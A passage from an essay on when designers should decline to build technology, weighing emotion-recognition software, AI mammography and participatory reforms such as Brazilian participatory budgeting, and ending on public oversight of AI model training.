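Some computer scientists think designers should more often decide not to build a technology. In *When the Implication Is Not to Design (Technology)*, a 2011 paper for researchers who study how people use computers, Eric Baumer and Six Silberman suggested that designers ask whether a simpler or non-technical approach would work as well, whether the technology would cause more trouble than the situation it addresses, and whether it solves a version of the problem that suits a computer instead of the actual problem.

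Software sold to read emotions from faces fails the last of these tests. A camera can detect a scowl, but a 2019 review led by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett found that people scowl only about 30% of the time when they are angry. If an employer used scowls to find angry staff, it would miss most of them and accuse others who were just concentrating. In June 2022 Microsoft announced that it would stop selling emotion recognition, saying experts did not agree on what emotions are or whether software could infer them reliably across different groups of people. It kept facial analysis for an app that describes the world to blind people, for whom even a rough description can be useful.

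Microsoft's decision applied only to Microsoft, and Amazon continued to offer a similar feature. The European Union's ban on inferring emotions at work applies to every supplier, which is a reason to leave some decisions about what not to build to legislators.

Refusing to build a technology also has drawbacks, and people rarely notice them because nobody can see the benefits of a product that doesn't exist. If Swedish hospitals had refused to let AI help read mammograms, screening would have found fewer cancers and no one would have known. A critic who recommends not building something should say what people will do instead and measure how well it works.

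### When reform is the reflex

"Change the institutions" can be as vague as "build an app", since neither phrase specifies who has to do what or how anyone would know that it had worked. Schneider, in *Shells and peripherals*, worries about "political deskilling", in which people who expect technology to solve their problems lose the habit of governing themselves. He advises his students to avoid the word "technology" and name the particular system they mean. Critics could apply the same rule to "institutions", "participation" and "democracy". Schneider recommends "self-governing" as the alternative but does not describe a decision that people would make differently.

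Even specific reforms do not always work. In Uganda in the mid-2000s, the economists Martina Björkman and Jakob Svensson tested a kind of participation that many critics of solutionism would favour. Residents near 25 rural clinics received reports on their clinic's performance, then met its staff and agreed on improvements. A year later, deaths among children under five were 33% lower than around 25 similar clinics. A decade later, Pia Raffler, Daniel Posner and Doug Parkerson ran a similar programme across 376 health centres. Patients received slightly better treatment, but child mortality did not fall.

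In Kenya, Tessa Bold and colleagues compared how a charity and the government ran the same reform, hiring extra teachers on short contracts. Test scores rose only in the schools where the charity managed the scheme. Institutional capacity matters as much for reforms as it does for school laptops, and a critic who blames a failed app on a weak ministry can't assume that the same ministry will carry out a reform well.

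Participatory budgeting in Brazil has a better record, and it is probably the closest thing to an Investment Board that anyone has tried widely. From 1989, residents of Porto Alegre met in neighbourhood assemblies to choose their priorities and elect delegates, who helped divide up the city's investment budget. Well over a hundred Brazilian municipalities copied the idea. The economist Sónia Gonçalves compared municipalities with and without participatory budgeting between 1990 and 2004. Those with it spent a larger share of their budgets on sanitation and health, which residents had asked for, and their infant mortality fell by roughly one or two more deaths per 1,000 births than in the others.

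The sewers and clinics were old technology, and the reform changed who decided where to put them. But municipalities did not adopt the reform at random, and many had left-wing mayors who might have spent more on health anyway. Gonçalves controlled for lasting differences between municipalities, but she could not rule out the effects of those mayors' other policies. The reform also depended on having money to divide. Porto Alegre suspended the process in 2017, after years of being slow to build the projects residents had voted for.

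The Brazilian evidence supports Benanav on the point Morozov doubted, since thousands of people did spend their evenings discussing drainage. It supports him less on AI, because residents can see whether their street floods and whether the city has fixed it, but they can't easily tell whether a language model is safe or whether a larger one would be worth the money. A city could reasonably let residents choose between an AI translation service and a new clinic. A national board deciding how powerful a model to train would also need independent experts to test the models, and the authority to stop the training.
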